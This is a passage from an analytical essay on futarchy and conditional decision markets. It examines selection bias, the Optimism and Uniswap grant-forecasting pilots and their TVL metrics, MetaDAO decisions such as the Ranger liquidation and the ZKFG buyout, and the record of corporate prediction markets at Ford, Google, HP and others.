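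To limit the harm from randomising, Hanson suggests doing it in one direction only, by randomly rejecting perhaps 5% of the changes that the market would have accepted. Missing a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. A commenter on *Decision Selection Bias* asks whether the trades would also have to depend on the random draw, and the headquarters example suggests that they would. If all fail trades stand, the random rejections raise the fail price only from $84 to about $85.50, because most rejections are still ordinary ones. If fail trades stand only after a random rejection, the fail price becomes $116, which is what the firm is worth without the headquarters in the cases where the market would have approved it. Comparing this with $111 correctly shows a $5 loss. But fail trades would then stand in at most one case in 20, so few people would have much reason to work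 out what the fail price should be.

### Looking for the bias in real markets

There is no sign that any of the main deployments randomises. MetaDAO and Combinator both apply fixed rules.

The accuracy checks planned for the Gnosis and Velora pilots can't detect selection bias. In the headquarters example, the pass price is $111 and the shares are worth $111 on average when the proposal passes, so the market would look perfectly accurate even though following it would be a mistake.

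Researchers could instead compare proposals that only just passed with proposals that only just failed, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. This would take far more decisions than these organisations have made. If token prices typically vary by 20% over the period studied, detecting a 5% effect with reasonable confidence takes about 250 decisions on each side of the threshold. Galaxy had counted 62 decisions by March 2025, and most were probably not close. Manipulation would also spoil the comparison, because someone buying a decision aims to get the proposal just above the threshold. Randomising a small share of decisions would require even more of them. An organisation that randomised 1% would need to make 50,000 decisions to produce 500 random ones.

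An easier test would be to run markets on proposals that can't affect the token's value. A persistent gap between their pass and fail prices would have to come from selection, manipulation or thin trading, although the test alone wouldn't show which.

Ford's internal markets in the mid-2000s are weak evidence of the bias. Employees forecast how much interest customers would show in a possible car feature if the company chose to test it, and the features with low and middling prices turned out to be overpriced. Ordinary optimism about the company's ideas could explain this, but so could selection, because a decision to test a feature suggests that somebody sees merit in it.

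## Grants chosen by forecast: Optimism and Uniswap

A $100,000 grant is 0.01% of the value of a DAO worth $1 billion, so no trader could detect its effect in the price of the DAO's token. Hajjar gives this kind of confounding as one reason to use a metric other than the token's price. Butter's 2025 grant markets for Optimism and the Uniswap Foundation used such a metric, total value locked (TVL).

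In Butter's design, a trader can split one dollar into two tokens, one that gains value as the metric rises and one that gains value as it falls. Butter gives the example of an app that might handle between $0 and $1 million of orders in a year. If it handles $300,000, the first token pays 30 cents and the second pays 70 cents. During the year, a price of 40 cents for the first token amounts to a forecast of $400,000.

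### Forecasters against a committee

Optimism's forecasters and its Grants Council each chose five projects from the same list of 22 to receive grants of 100,000 OP. Optimism judged the choices by how much each project's TVL on the Superchain grew in the 84 days from 20 March to 12 June.

The forecasters bet play money, and newcomers started with 50 PLAY tokens. According to Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025), the best 30 shared 10,000 OP, with 6,000 going to the top three. Everyone else got nothing, whether their forecasts were nearly right or far off, so anyone hoping for a large prize had good reason to gamble. A single grant was worth ten times the whole prize pool, so applicants' friends had a strong reason to push prices up.

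Optimism removed 4,122 suspected bots, which made up about nine in ten sign-ups. The remaining 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades, or about 14 each. Almost 89% of these forecasters were new to Optimism's governance. Optimism had expected a better turnout from its regular participants, who knew more about the Superchain and started with more tokens.

The table shows every project that either group put in its top five.

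| Project | Forecast TVL growth | Forecasters' rank | Council's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | $59 million | 1 | 2 |
| SuperForm | $48 million | 2 | 3 |
| Balancer & Beets | $47 million | 3 | 6 |
| Avantis | $44 million | 4 | Below 10 |
| Polynomial | $41.2 million | 5 | Below 10 |
| Extra Finance | $39.7 million | 7 | 1 |
| Reservoir Protocol | $38.8 million | 8 | 5 |
| Gyroscope | $37.4 million | 10 | 4 |

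Both groups included Rocket Pool and SuperForm in their five picks. Two people choosing five names at random would agree on at least two nearly a third of the time, so this overlap could easily be chance. Their top tens were more alike, with seven projects in common (six, according to Optimism's text). An overlap of seven would happen by chance only about 5% of the time.

The forecasters' five projects gained about $32.5 million more TVL than the council's five. Most of the difference came from Balancer & Beets, which the council ranked sixth, one point behind Reservoir Protocol. Two more points would have put it among the council's choices and removed most of the gap.

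The forecasters' choices also had a wider spread of results than the council's. They included the two projects that grew most and the worst performer of all those either group chose. Five projects drawn at random would include both of the top two only about 4% of the time, so the fact that the forecasters picked both is the best evidence in their favour. But it comes from a single contest, and Optimism noticed the pattern only after seeing the results.

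Both groups made the same mistake about Rocket Pool, which ended with no Superchain TVL. It was encouraging people to use its token, rETH, on the Superchain, but the contest counted only TVL in Rocket Pool itself. The forecasters' favourite therefore seems to have had no way to gain TVL that counted. The trading screen showed the definition, but if any traders noticed the problem, their trades did not lower the price.

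### Forecasts that were far too high

According to a commenter on the results, the five winners were forecast to grow by a total of about $239 million but grew by about $31 million, so the forecasts were almost eight times the growth achieved. They were also well above the projects' own estimates.

Optimism blames the play money, which let forecasters exaggerate without risking real money, and the grants, which gave projects a reason to push up their own prices. It also suspects that each market's initial liquidity of 50 million play tokens anchored the forecasts. That would fit the published forecasts for the top ten, which all lie between $37 million and $59 million.

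The contracts' payout scale may have added to the error. A price of 0.412 stood for $41.2 million, which implies a scale from zero to $100 million. If a fall in TVL counted as zero, the fair price for a project equally likely to gain or lose $20 million would have stood for $10 million of growth, even though its expected growth was zero.

A ranking can be useful even if every forecast is too high. However, the forecasts for the fifth and sixth projects, Polynomial and Silo, were only about $36,000 apart, and both were more than $41 million. With errors this large, that gap was a poor reason to give a grant to one and not the other.

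### The council as a control group

Council members objected that they made a poor control group. They said they had received little more than names on a spreadsheet, with no details of how the projects would use a grant, whereas they normally examine and improve detailed plans. Some left part of their ballots blank. They suggested comparing the forecasters with a random selection instead.

The Optimism Foundation replied that it had advised the council to follow its usual process, but that the council had been free to run it as it liked. If the council gathered less information than normal, the Foundation said, that was the council's decision. The Foundation agreed, though, that this would shrink a difference the experiment was meant to observe.

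Whoever was at fault, the contest did not test the council at its best. A random selection would also have been hard to beat, because it would have included Balancer & Beets 23% of the time. The results therefore can't show that markets choose better grants than a well-informed committee.

### Whether the grants did anything

Optimism's forecasters estimated how much each project would grow with a grant, and the contest ranked projects by that estimate rather than by how much of the growth the grant would cause. A project that was going to grow anyway could therefore win ahead of one that needed the money.

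Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* tried to isolate the grants' effect by comparing projects just above the cut-off, such as Polynomial, with those just below it, such as Silo. Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity.

The grants had no statistically significant effect on TVL after three months once Optimism accounted for the projects' TVL since December 2024, though the estimated effect was still positive. The grants had initially seemed to raise TVL, but the projects' TVL had already been following different trends. Most of the 8,514 observations in the analysis were repeated readings of the same 22 projects, which gave a more precise picture of each project but did not add any projects to the comparison.

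The comparison had a more basic weakness, because it treated the forecasters' five projects as having received grants and the other 17 as having received none. But Optimism's list of awards shows that the council gave 100,000 OP to Silo, Extra Finance, Reservoir Protocol and Gyroscope, four of the five projects just below the cut-off. The analysis largely compared one set of grant winners with another, so it might have found little effect even if the grants worked well.

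Butter has made much stronger claims. In an early pitch to the Ethereum Foundation, it credited the forecasters' choices with $22.5 million of TVL and the council's with $2.5 million. *InfoFi Domain* (McKenzie-Landell, 2025), by Butter's chief executive, claims $61.50 of TVL per OP for the forecasters and $0.28 for the council, "a 219x improvement". Multiplied by 500,000 OP, those figures come to about $31 million and $140,000. The ratio is so large mainly because the council's figure is close to zero. Both figures also include all of the projects' growth, whether or not the grants caused it.

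### Uniswap's real-money market

The Uniswap Foundation's markets concerned Unichain, Uniswap's own blockchain. Four lending services, Compound, Euler, Morpho and Venus, competed for the first grant in July 2025, and traders bet on them in USDC. The Foundation set aside another $100,000 across both planned rounds to subsidise traders and liquidity providers (Uniswap Foundation, *Lending Protocol Growth Grant distributed via CFMs*). It first planned to measure TVL over three months (Abolfathi, 2025, *Apply Now*) but later shortened the period to 30 days.

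Morpho won. *Builder Update #34* (Schreder, 2025) reports that 29 forecasters traded more than $70,000, and that Morpho's average TVL over the following 30 days was $207 million, 11.8% above the forecast. That implies a forecast of about $185 million. Liam, who submitted Morpho's application, had already given $185 million as Morpho's own estimate, so the market may have added little to what was public.

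The 11.8% error is not directly comparable with Optimism's much larger one, because Optimism's forecasters predicted growth while Uniswap's predicted total TVL, and Morpho already had $128 million on Unichain when it applied. Measured as growth, the forecast was about $57 million and the result about $79 million. That is still much closer than Optimism's forecasts. Real money, the shorter period and the applicants' published estimates may each be part of the reason.

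#### What decided the winner

Geer said that the grant would go to the service with the highest forecast TVL. But a trader called Bryan says in RAC FM's *Chatting CFMs on Unichain wif Bryan & Kyle* (2025) that each service had two markets, one forecasting its TVL with the grant and one without, and that the service with the largest gap between the two forecasts won. His account fits the numbers better. While trading was under way, Kanv reported in *Unichain growth CFM 1* that Euler already had $230 million, which would have made it the obvious winner on total TVL.

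Choosing by the gap improved on Optimism's contest, because the aim was to find where the money would make the most difference. But it also gave applicants a second price to manipulate. Suppose traders expect a service to reach $185 million with the grant and $150 million without it, and a rival's gap is $42 million. Someone who pushes the no-grant forecast down to $140 million widens the service's gap from $35 million to $45 million, and the service wins. The exchange then cancels the trades that lowered the forecast, so they cost money only if the service loses.

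Bryan suspects that someone at Morpho did this, but he offers no trading records. He recalls that the forecast for Morpho without the grant was about $120 million. If he remembers correctly, traders expected Morpho to shrink without a grant, while Morpho itself expected to reach $150 million. Such a low forecast could reflect manipulation or honest pessimism. Morpho did have an incentive to manipulate the market, because the $100,000 grant was larger than the reported trading in all the markets combined.

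#### Insiders and the missing crowd

Bryan's firm, Alpha Growth, was competing for a grant on behalf of Compound and would have earned a fee for distributing it. He also traded with his own money and bet against Compound because he knew that it had no plans to act. He finished second in the rankings by profit. His trades probably made the forecast for Compound more accurate, but they also meant that he would profit if TVL was low at the protocol his firm represented. Schreder names insider participation as one of the pilot's problems.

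Excluding insiders might have left almost nobody to trade. Bryan's main lesson was that "wisdom of the crowds requires crowds", and he thinks few people outside the industry care which lending service has the most deposits. He spent about five hours discussing the design with the organisers and another three or four trading before he understood it. For most people, the possible winnings from a $70,000 market would not justify that effort.

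#### The second round

The market for the two $400,000 grants was scheduled for 11 to 15 August, and Schreder's *Uniswap Builder Update #29* (2025) still gave that starting date in July. But on 14 August, Bryan spoke of the next Unichain market as still to come. Neither Schreder's September update nor the Foundation's list of grants in *Uniswap Foundation Ecosystem Update* (Walsh, 2025) mentions a second round. No results appear to have been published, and the round probably never ran, which would leave only one grant in the real-money experiment.

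### What TVL adds and how people can inflate it

Optimism's contracts paid out on a published metric, so anyone could see that the forecasts were almost eight times too high. A similar error in a market on token prices could go unnoticed. An outside metric also lets traders compare projects that have no token in common.

But an accurate TVL figure doesn't show why TVL changed. McKenzie-Landell credits Morpho's grant with $77.8 million of additional TVL in 30 days. That is roughly Morpho's entire growth since its application, including the $22 million that Morpho expected without the grant. Morpho also had approval to distribute $500,000 of other rewards on Unichain, and Walsh lists a separate $250,000 from the Foundation for Morpho's lending incentives. Owocki, who reviewed McKenzie-Landell's proposal, asked for rigorous counterfactuals to support such claims.

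TVL can rise without anyone making a deposit. If an application holds 10,000 ETH and the price of ETH rises from $2,000 to $2,500, its TVL rises by $5 million. One commenter on Optimism's results asked for the figures in euros and ETH for this reason. Measuring TVL in ETH would remove the effect for ETH deposits, but it would make dollar deposits seem to shrink whenever ETH rose.

Borrowing can inflate the figure as well. Uniswap Foundation's *About the Conditional Funding Markets (CFM) category* specifies that TVL would include borrowed money. A customer who deposits $1 million, borrows 80% of it, deposits that and keeps repeating the process eventually creates

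$1 million ÷ (1 − 0.8) = $5 million

of deposits from $1 million of new money. Lenders call this looping, and both Morpho and Euler described it in their applications as part of their plans for Unichain. It is a real service with willing customers, so it isn't necessarily an attempt to cheat. But it makes a lending service look much larger than the amount people have brought to it.

Services can also attract deposits temporarily by paying depositors extra until the measurement ends. Paying an extra 5% a year to attract $10 million for 30 days costs about $41,000, less than half of the Unichain grant. While the markets were open, Euler promised to spend at least $150,000 on incentives before the markets settled. The 30-day average keeps anyone from inflating the result much by borrowing a large sum for one afternoon, but it doesn't measure whether depositors stay afterward. Gauntlet, a firm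 that ran a separate rewards campaign on Unichain, found that money left some trading pools as soon as the rewards ended. Walsh put Morpho's TVL at $141 million in September, about a third below its August average, though the September figure may not include borrowed money.

The applicants' estimates deserve similar caution. Euler said it aimed for $50 to $100 of TVL growth per dollar spent, or $5 million to $10 million from this grant, yet it forecast that the grant would add $42 million. Traders had five days to judge such claims, and an applicant that exaggerated could gain $100,000 if traders believed its claims.

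Optimism's proposed remedies are real money, more grants, a longer measuring period and a metric that depends less on the wider market. Together with the Uniswap Foundation and researchers at Emory University, it also planned to look at user retention and revenue. Both are harder than deposits to raise temporarily with incentives, but a grant may take longer to change them.

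## Decisions judged by token price: MetaDAO's record

MetaDAO's markets settle without a measured result, so nobody can score its decisions the way Optimism scored its grants. The record consists of what traders approved or rejected and what happened to the organisations afterwards.

Solana Compass' project profile, *MetaDAO*, cites MetaDAO's documentation for a total of 96 proposals from 14 organisations since November 2023. The total combines proposals that passed with those that failed, so it gives no pass rate. The closest substitute is Pine Analytics' *The Bull Case for $META*, which sorts the proposals of projects launched on MetaDAO into four types and describes how each had usually fared by early 2026. It gives no exact figures, and it argues for buying MetaDAO's token.

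The first four rows of the table follow Pine's types. The other three rows group decisions described by Galaxy, the *MetaDAO* filing on Blockworks' transparency pages, and two news reports, Blockworks' *Ranger's ICO starts today, and MetaDAO eyes a reset* and ChainCatcher's *The proposal of the Solana ecological governance experimental project MetaDAO* (2024). Those three rows are based on a few decisions that attracted attention, so they are a poor guide to how often such proposals pass.

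| Proposal | Usual result | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Buy back tokens that trade below the value of the treasury | Almost always passed | mtnCapital's buybacks in 2025 |
| Change the team's budget | Almost always passed | Up to $240,000 a month for MetaDAO's developers |
| Make a one-off payment | Usually passed | Security audits |
| Sell tokens below the market price | Usually failed | Offers by Hawkins and Pantera; the $6 million sale in October 2025 |
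| Destroy tokens | Passed | 970,000 META in March 2024; about 60,000 META in January 2026; 259 million of Sanctum's CLOUD tokens in September 2026 |
| Invest treasury money | Failed | mtnCapital's proposed investments; a swap of 150,000 USDC for another currency, ISC, in November 2024 |
| Close the project and pay out its treasury | Usually passed | mtnCapital, Ranger and ZKFG |

Much of this pattern follows from arithmetic. Suppose a project has 10 million tokens and $8 million in its treasury, or 80 cents per token, but the token trades at 60 cents. If it spends $1.2 million buying back 2 million tokens, it has $6.8 million left for 8 million tokens, or 85 cents each. If it closes and pays out the treasury, a holder gets 80 cents for a token that would have sold for 60. Traders can check both results without knowing anything about the product, but they need research to judge whether an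 investment is worth more than its cost.

The fund mtnCapital is the purest example. According to Galaxy, it had raised about $5.2 million by April 2025 and left every investment decision to conditional markets. Traders rejected all the investments and approved only buybacks, and the fund then dissolved and returned its money. Galaxy counts this as a success because holders got their money back without needing a manager's consent, and because the markets prevented bad investments. The first reason is sound, but a rule of never investing would also have prevented bad investments and would have cost less to run. Most companies that a fund turns down carry on with other people's money, so someone could test whether traders were discerning or merely cautious by comparing the companies' later value with the prices mtnCapital would have paid.

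Pine observes that teams and traders have mostly agreed, except about liquidations. Proposals that everyone supports reveal less about futarchy than disputed ones do, since a vote would have approved them too.

### The token sale that failed and the one that passed

In October 2025, MetaDAO's team proposed to issue 1,470,768 new META tokens and sell them to two venture capital firms, DBA and Variant, for $6 million. The price was $4.0795 a token, about 31% below the market according to the Lightspeed article *Galaxy's Solana thesis*, and the buyers could have resold immediately. MetaDAO had $1.8 million in cash, enough for about two years, and wanted the money to keep operating for longer and possibly hire. The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* reported that the proposal failed on 13 October after about $878,800 of trading.

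The discount was large, but the sale would have cost each holder fairly little. The offer valued MetaDAO at $85 million, which implies about 20.8 million existing tokens. At a market price of $5.91, those tokens were worth about $123 million. With the investors' cash and the new tokens included, each token would have been worth

($123 million + $6 million) ÷ 22.3 million = $5.79,

a fall of 2%. To break even, traders had to believe that the money and the new investors would add at least 2% to MetaDAO's value. To lift the pass price 3% above the fail price, they had to expect about 5%. Under the minus 3% threshold that MetaDAO now gives to teams' own proposals, the discount alone would not have blocked the sale.

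META rose by more than 16%, to over $6.95, as the market closed. Avoiding a 2% loss can explain only a small part of that gain, so the rise doesn't prove that traders chose well. The Defiant also credits the success of Umbra's token sale, which had just taken place on MetaDAO.

DBA's co-founder, Jon Charbonneau, conceded that the discount had been too big. He also thought it a mistake to publish exact terms. Under those terms, the discount grew from 31% to 41% when META reached $6.95, so an offer that traders might have debated at the start looked much worse by the end.

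Later that month, traders approved a different kind of sale. Pine Analytics reports that MetaDAO could sell up to 2 million META privately, provided it disclosed each sale within 24 hours, and that the sales raised $10 million. MEXC's *Statistics* (2025), relaying a post on X, lists buyers for $9.9 million of that. The table's last column is calculated from the other two.

| Buyer | Paid | Price per token | Tokens |
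|---|---|---|---|
| Variant | $2.5 million | $8.60 | 291,000 |
| 6MV | $1.5 million | About $6.35 | 236,000 |
| Paradigm | $5.9 million | $7.83 | 754,000 |
| All three | $9.9 million | $7.73 on average | 1.28 million |
| DBA and Variant, in the failed sale | $6 million | $4.08 | 1.47 million |

MetaDAO raised 65% more money for 13% fewer tokens. Variant paid more than twice its earlier price. *Investing in MetaDAO*, the announcement by Variant partners Barabander and Longarzo, opens with "second time's a charm".

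This is probably holders' clearest gain from refusing a proposal, though some of it was luck. META happened to rise in the meantime, and MetaDAO could wait because it had two years of cash. A project with one month of cash might not have found a second buyer.

The successful proposal also gave the market less to decide. Traders approved a maximum number of tokens, and the team then negotiated a price with each buyer. Charbonneau compared this to how company boards issue shares. It prevents offers from becoming outdated during three days of trading, but holders have to trust the negotiators and can object only after a sale.

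### Ranger Finance: protection or raid?

Ranger Finance ran a service that searched several crypto exchanges for the best price on perpetual futures, which are bets on an asset's price that have no expiry date. In January 2026 it raised $8 million through MetaDAO by selling tokens at $0.80 each. Buyers had offered more than $86 million.

The token soon fell below its sale price and was down almost 19% within three days. Some holders proposed spending $2 million from the treasury to buy tokens back. SolanaFloor's *$RNGR Buyback Proposal Sparks Debate on Ownership Coins* quotes critics who called this "exit liquidity", meaning cash that lets disappointed buyers sell and leave. Ranger's founders called the proposal short-term and said they would not trade on it. Separately, the project used $2 million raised above its minimum target to fund a standing offer to buy tokens near the sale price.

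On 3 March, holders proposed liquidating the treasury. They accused the team of misstating its 2025 revenue to attract buyers, and argued that most of its users were only hoping for free tokens. The proposal passed after three days of trading. According to SolanaFloor's Japanese report, the liquidation made $5.04 million from the treasury and the trading pool available to holders, while the code and brand went back to Ranger's parent company, Glint House. The team said it would continue with a narrower range of products.

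Ranger Finance co-founder Barrett Williams announced in May that the company was closing and that staff, contributors and vendors would not receive everything they were owed, according to SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Winds Down After Delayed Funding, Treasury Liquidation & Drift Exploit*.

#### The case for protection

Holders recovered 63% of what the sale raised. If the standing offer's full $2 million was spent, that money had already gone to other holders in exchange for their tokens, and less than $1 million had gone elsewhere. In most token sales the team controls the funds, and buyers who feel cheated can only sell at a loss or go to court.

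Williams' account partly supports the holders. He said Ranger had been running short of cash before the sale, some people had kept working despite late pay because they expected the new money, and the company had grown beyond what it could afford. Other community members asked why Ranger had sold tokens in that condition. Williams answered that the sale was to extend the company's runway and speed up its growth.

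Holders might also have lost much of the $5 million if they had left it with Ranger. Williams says that a later hack of Drift, a trading service that Ranger used, wiped out the company's remaining momentum and the personal capital that had kept it going. The hack cost users across several services about $285 million.

#### The case for a raid

The accusation of false figures may not have affected the result. If Ranger's token was trading below its share of the treasury, liquidation would have paid holders more than selling, whether or not the team had misled anyone. Traders would then have had no need to examine the revenue figures, so the prices cannot show what they believed about them.

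By Williams' account, the company had also had use of the money for only about two months, and the liquidation upset its budgets for staff, suppliers and growth. The founder of Omnipair, another crypto project, said on a podcast that MetaDAO had not got rid of the "rug pull", in which a team runs off with investors' money, but had given investors a way to do it to founders. Others warned that good start-ups would now raise money elsewhere.

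The most serious objection to judging decisions by token price is that some people went unpaid. A supplier's unpaid invoice lowers the token price only if it will cost the holders something, and a project about to close has no future business to lose. When an ordinary company is liquidated, creditors are paid before shareholders. At Ranger, holders received $5.04 million while workers were not paid in full, although the treasury may have had no legal duty to pay the wages if the parent company owed them.

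Taking the money was probably in the holders' own interests. It is harder to prove that they were short-sighted, because a company that could not pay its staff before the sale might have failed within months anyway. The decision clearly harmed outsiders, and better forecasts would not have prevented this, because the token price was never meant to reflect their interests. A rule that a project must settle wages and invoices before any payout would have prevented most of the harm, and buyers could have allowed for that cost before they bought.

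### The ZKFG buyout

ZKFG was the original token of Zinc, a Solana application that by mid-2026 was earning substantial fees and had a newer token. In June, ZKFG's largest holders tried to take it private by buying out the other holders.

Traders approved a first offer of up to $0.15 a token, but nobody carried it out. It had no arrangement for holding the buyers' money, its terms on intellectual property were unclear, and its instructions to the blockchain were invalid. Zinc opposed a second, revised version from another party. The third and final proposal came from Zinc's founder and a group with about 65% of the tokens in circulation. It passed on 20 June after $647,450 of trading. According to Solana Compass (2026), if the buyers placed enough money in escrow within seven days, holders could exchange each token for $0.15 for at least a year, and Zinc's operator would receive the intellectual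 property. Otherwise, nothing would change.

The pass price closed at $0.1614, 4.5% above the fail price of $0.1545. Solana Compass interprets this gap as the value of the deal to holders. But the deal would turn each token into a claim on $0.15, so buyers in the pass market were paying 7.6% more than they could expect to get back.

A promised gift of ZINC tokens does not explain the difference, because it went only to people who had held ZKFG on 25 May. Nor does the chance that the escrow would fail. If q is the chance that the buyers fund the escrow, and X is what a token would be worth if they don't, the pass price should be

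q × $0.15 + (1 − q) × X.

X would have to be about $0.26 to give a pass price of $0.1614 if q were 90%, and $0.17 even if q were 50%. Yet traders valued the token at only $0.1545 if the whole proposal failed, and a failed escrow would leave holders in much the same position. The proposal also allowed MetaDAO to distribute unclaimed money after a year, but few people would pay 7.6% extra for the possibility of that.

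A likelier explanation is that someone who wanted the deal bid the price up. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* warns that proposers can do this. An outsider's proposal needed a pass price of at least $0.1591. At $0.15, 2.9% below the fail price, it would have failed, although a team-sponsored proposal would have narrowly passed. A buyer who paid $0.1614 for tokens worth $0.15 would lose 1.1 cents on each, or about $11,400 on a million, which is a small sum for control of a profitable application's intellectual property. The published prices don't show who was buying, and careless traders could have produced the same result. Blockchain records of the wallets involved could help settle the question.

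Nobody corrected the price, either. The ordinary token was trading at about $0.1565, so anyone confident that the proposal would pass could have bought it, deposited it in the vault and sold the pass version for $0.1614. The gain would have been 3%, or $490 on 100,000 tokens before fees. Opponents also had few tokens to sell. Only 3.0 to 3.9 million were eligible for the payout, so if the proposers held 65% of those, everyone else's were worth about $160,000 to $205,000 at the redemption price.

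A small holder who redeemed at $0.15 received about 4% less than the market price just before the decision. The large trading volume did not protect such holders, even though traders exchanged more money than the entire buyout was expected to pay (at most $585,000).

### Why later prices cannot settle the matter

An obvious way to check MetaDAO's decisions is to see whether token prices rose afterwards. The trouble is that small crypto tokens move a great deal for other reasons. If a token typically moves 6% a day and each day's movement is independent of the last, its return over 30 days varies by

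6% × √30 ≈ 33%.

Suppose good decisions add 3% on average. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. With n decisions, this requires

n = (2.8 × 33% ÷ 3%)² ≈ 940,

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the usual cut-off for a 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84, the margin needed for 80% power. The number depends heavily on how long the researchers wait.

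| Time after the decision | Typical variation in return | Decisions needed to detect a 3% gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 6% | About 30 |
| 7 days | 16% | About 220 |
| 30 days | 33% | About 940 |
| 90 days | 57% | About 2,800 |

MetaDAO made 96 decisions in three years, or about 32 a year, so reaching 940 would take almost 30 years in all. With 96, researchers could reliably detect an average gain of about 9% over 30 days, but few ordinary decisions are worth that much. These figures are for estimating a single average. Comparing proposals that passed with proposals that failed would take about 1,900 of each, because both averages are uncertain.

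Using one-day returns, as in the one-day row, doesn't solve the problem, because traders usually know which way a market will go before it closes, and the ordinary price has already moved. If they see a 90% chance that a proposal will pass, and passing would raise the price by 3%, the price has only 0.3% left to rise when it passes. Detecting a change that small in one-day returns would take more than 3,000 decisions. A large move on the day of a decision can also have mostly other causes, as did the rise in META when the $6 million sale failed.

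Researchers can remove some of the noise by subtracting the wider crypto market's movement. If market movement accounted for half the variance, 470 decisions would be enough for the 30-day test. But many of MetaDAO's decisions concern the same few tokens at around the same time, so they provide less information than the same number of independent cases.

More data is available on DAOs that decide by vote. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) combines voting records with daily token prices from January 2021 to September 2026 and uses Bitcoin as the benchmark for the whole market. No equivalent study of MetaDAO's decisions seems to exist, and even a large one would be open to selection bias.

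### The VitaDAO simulation

Another approach is to compare decisions that a DAO made by voting with those futarchy would have produced. Weidener and Shilina did this in *Futarchy in decentralized science* for ten proposals from VitaDAO, which funds research on ageing. The two methods gave the same result for all ten.

Weidener and Shilina ran the simulation without traders or prices. For each proposal, they chose a measure of success, entered what had happened as the value if the proposal passed, and estimated the value if it failed. They then picked the option with the higher value. They published their figures for four of the ten proposals.

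| Proposal | Value if passed | Value if failed |
|---|---|---|
| Issue 10% more tokens to raise money | $4 million | $0.5 million |
| Fund the launch of Fission Pharma | 1 (launched) | 0 (not launched) |
| Formalise the election of stewards | 0.8 on an index of continuity | 0.3 |
| Back HDAX Therapeutics | $3.2 million and a milestone | 0 |

Full agreement was almost inevitable. The method requires a known result, so it covers only proposals that VitaDAO carried out. It compares that result with an estimate of what would have happened if the proposal had been rejected. Because that estimate is low, often zero, almost any project that achieved something counts as a correct decision. The selection also favoured proposals with well-documented results. VitaDAO's members rejected seven of the 26 proposals they considered between January 2024 and April 2025, and testing whether those rejections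 were right would have been more interesting.

Weidener and Shilina checked their result by raising and lowering the failure estimates by 20%, and the agreement held. But the check could not have changed the result for proposals such as Fission Pharma, whose failure estimates were zero.

They acknowledge most of these limits. Both are active in the same research community and knew how the votes had gone, and they describe the exercise as a stylised approximation, not a validation of futarchy. A real market would have had to forecast the results, whereas the simulation scored Fission Pharma's success as a certainty. Fission Pharma won only 51.6% of the vote, so members were evidently far from sure that it would succeed.

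## Prediction markets inside companies

Companies have used internal markets for far longer than DAOs have, but nearly all the company markets forecast events and left managers to decide what to do. Many traders competed for small prizes or a leaderboard ranking rather than cash. The record therefore mainly shows how well employees forecast their own company's affairs and what managers do with forecasts they are free to ignore.

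### Companies that bet on their own choices

The clearest exception predates futarchy. In the early 1980s, Jeffrey Wernick founded AVI Portfolio Services Company, which sold a model of financial risk. In *Hail Jeffrey Wernick*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson relays Wernick's account that the firm used markets for almost every decision.

For each of the 20 to 30 new features AVI considered for its model, people traded on the profit the feature would bring if the firm added it. AVI added five and cancelled the trades on the rest. Other conditional markets covered pricing and hiring. A hiring contract paid nothing if the recruit left within six months, and otherwise paid in proportion to an outside evaluator's rating of their work. Employees and many clients could trade by phoning or faxing a secretary, who kept the order book. At the peak, 15 to 20 markets were open at once, typically with $75,000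 to $250,000 at stake in each.

Those figures imply total stakes of $1 million to $5 million, which is a lot for a firm that grew from eight employees to 20, even with its clients trading too. A lawyer had devised a way to reward the best bettors without breaking the law, so the stakes may not have been ordinary cash bets. The account depends on what Wernick remembered decades later. He sold the firm in 1984 for a large profit, but a good product alone could explain that.

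Wernick says he then ran markets for another 10 to 15 years at a real estate business, with 60 to 80 employees and tenants trading. If so, he kept decision markets going far longer than any DAO has. He recalls no complaints of people betting against a colleague and then sabotaging them. However, he discouraged staff from talking to him about most things, so he might not have heard about it.

Ford came closer to a decision market than most large companies. In 2010 its employees traded on whether proposed car features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, would reach a set level of interest in focus groups. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) classes these as decision markets, but adds that Ford eventually showed every feature to a focus group and never cancelled a trade. Selection bias therefore can't explain why these markets overpriced the weaker features, which leaves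 optimism as the more likely cause. The traders had only about two weeks to learn from their mistakes.

Ford said in 2011 that it had decided against the vacuum cleaner and a bicycle carrier because of the trading. This was a sensible way to use a biased market, because traders overpriced weak features, which made a low price more reliable than a middling one. Ford later changed the rules so that contracts paid out according to the market's own final price, so traders had to guess what other traders would think.

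Cowgill and Zitzewitz list Best Buy, General Electric, Motorola, Qualcomm, Rite-Solutions and Starwood among the companies that ran similar markets, but do not indicate that any of them had to follow the prices. The label "decision market" can also mislead. Google's *Arithmancer*, a trading program whose code the company has published, began as an "internal corporate decision market", but its users just bet on how likely an event is.

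### Accuracy against experts

The best-known early markets were at Hewlett-Packard, where Kay-Yut Chen and the economist Charles Plott had employees trade on future printer sales. The markets' forecasts were more accurate than the company's own. At Siemens, a market predicted that a software project would miss its deadline, while the usual planning tools suggested the deadline could be met.

Both companies used real money but had only 20 to 60 traders, according to a literature survey quoted in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021). The companies supplied some of the money by giving traders a starting portfolio or matching their deposits, so employees had less of their own money at risk than the stakes might suggest.

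Cowgill and Zitzewitz's study is much larger, covering Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a private company that refines oil and makes chemicals and other materials. Cowgill helped start Google's market before he became an economist. The last row of the table compares the markets' forecasts with those of experts at the same company.

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
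| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Markets | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Trades | 70,706 | 9,258 | 12,655 |
| Rewards | $10,000 in raffle prizes each quarter | Several $100 gift certificates | Recognition for the best traders |
| Main subjects | Company goals | Weekly sales and car features | Economic figures, commodity prices and politics |
| Mean squared error | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8% to 9% lower |

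Mean squared error averages the squares of the forecast errors, so it exaggerates differences in the size of a typical error. After taking the square root, Ford's 26% reduction in error becomes 14%. If the experts' forecasts of a week's sales were typically off by 1,000 vehicles, the market's forecasts would have been off by about 860.

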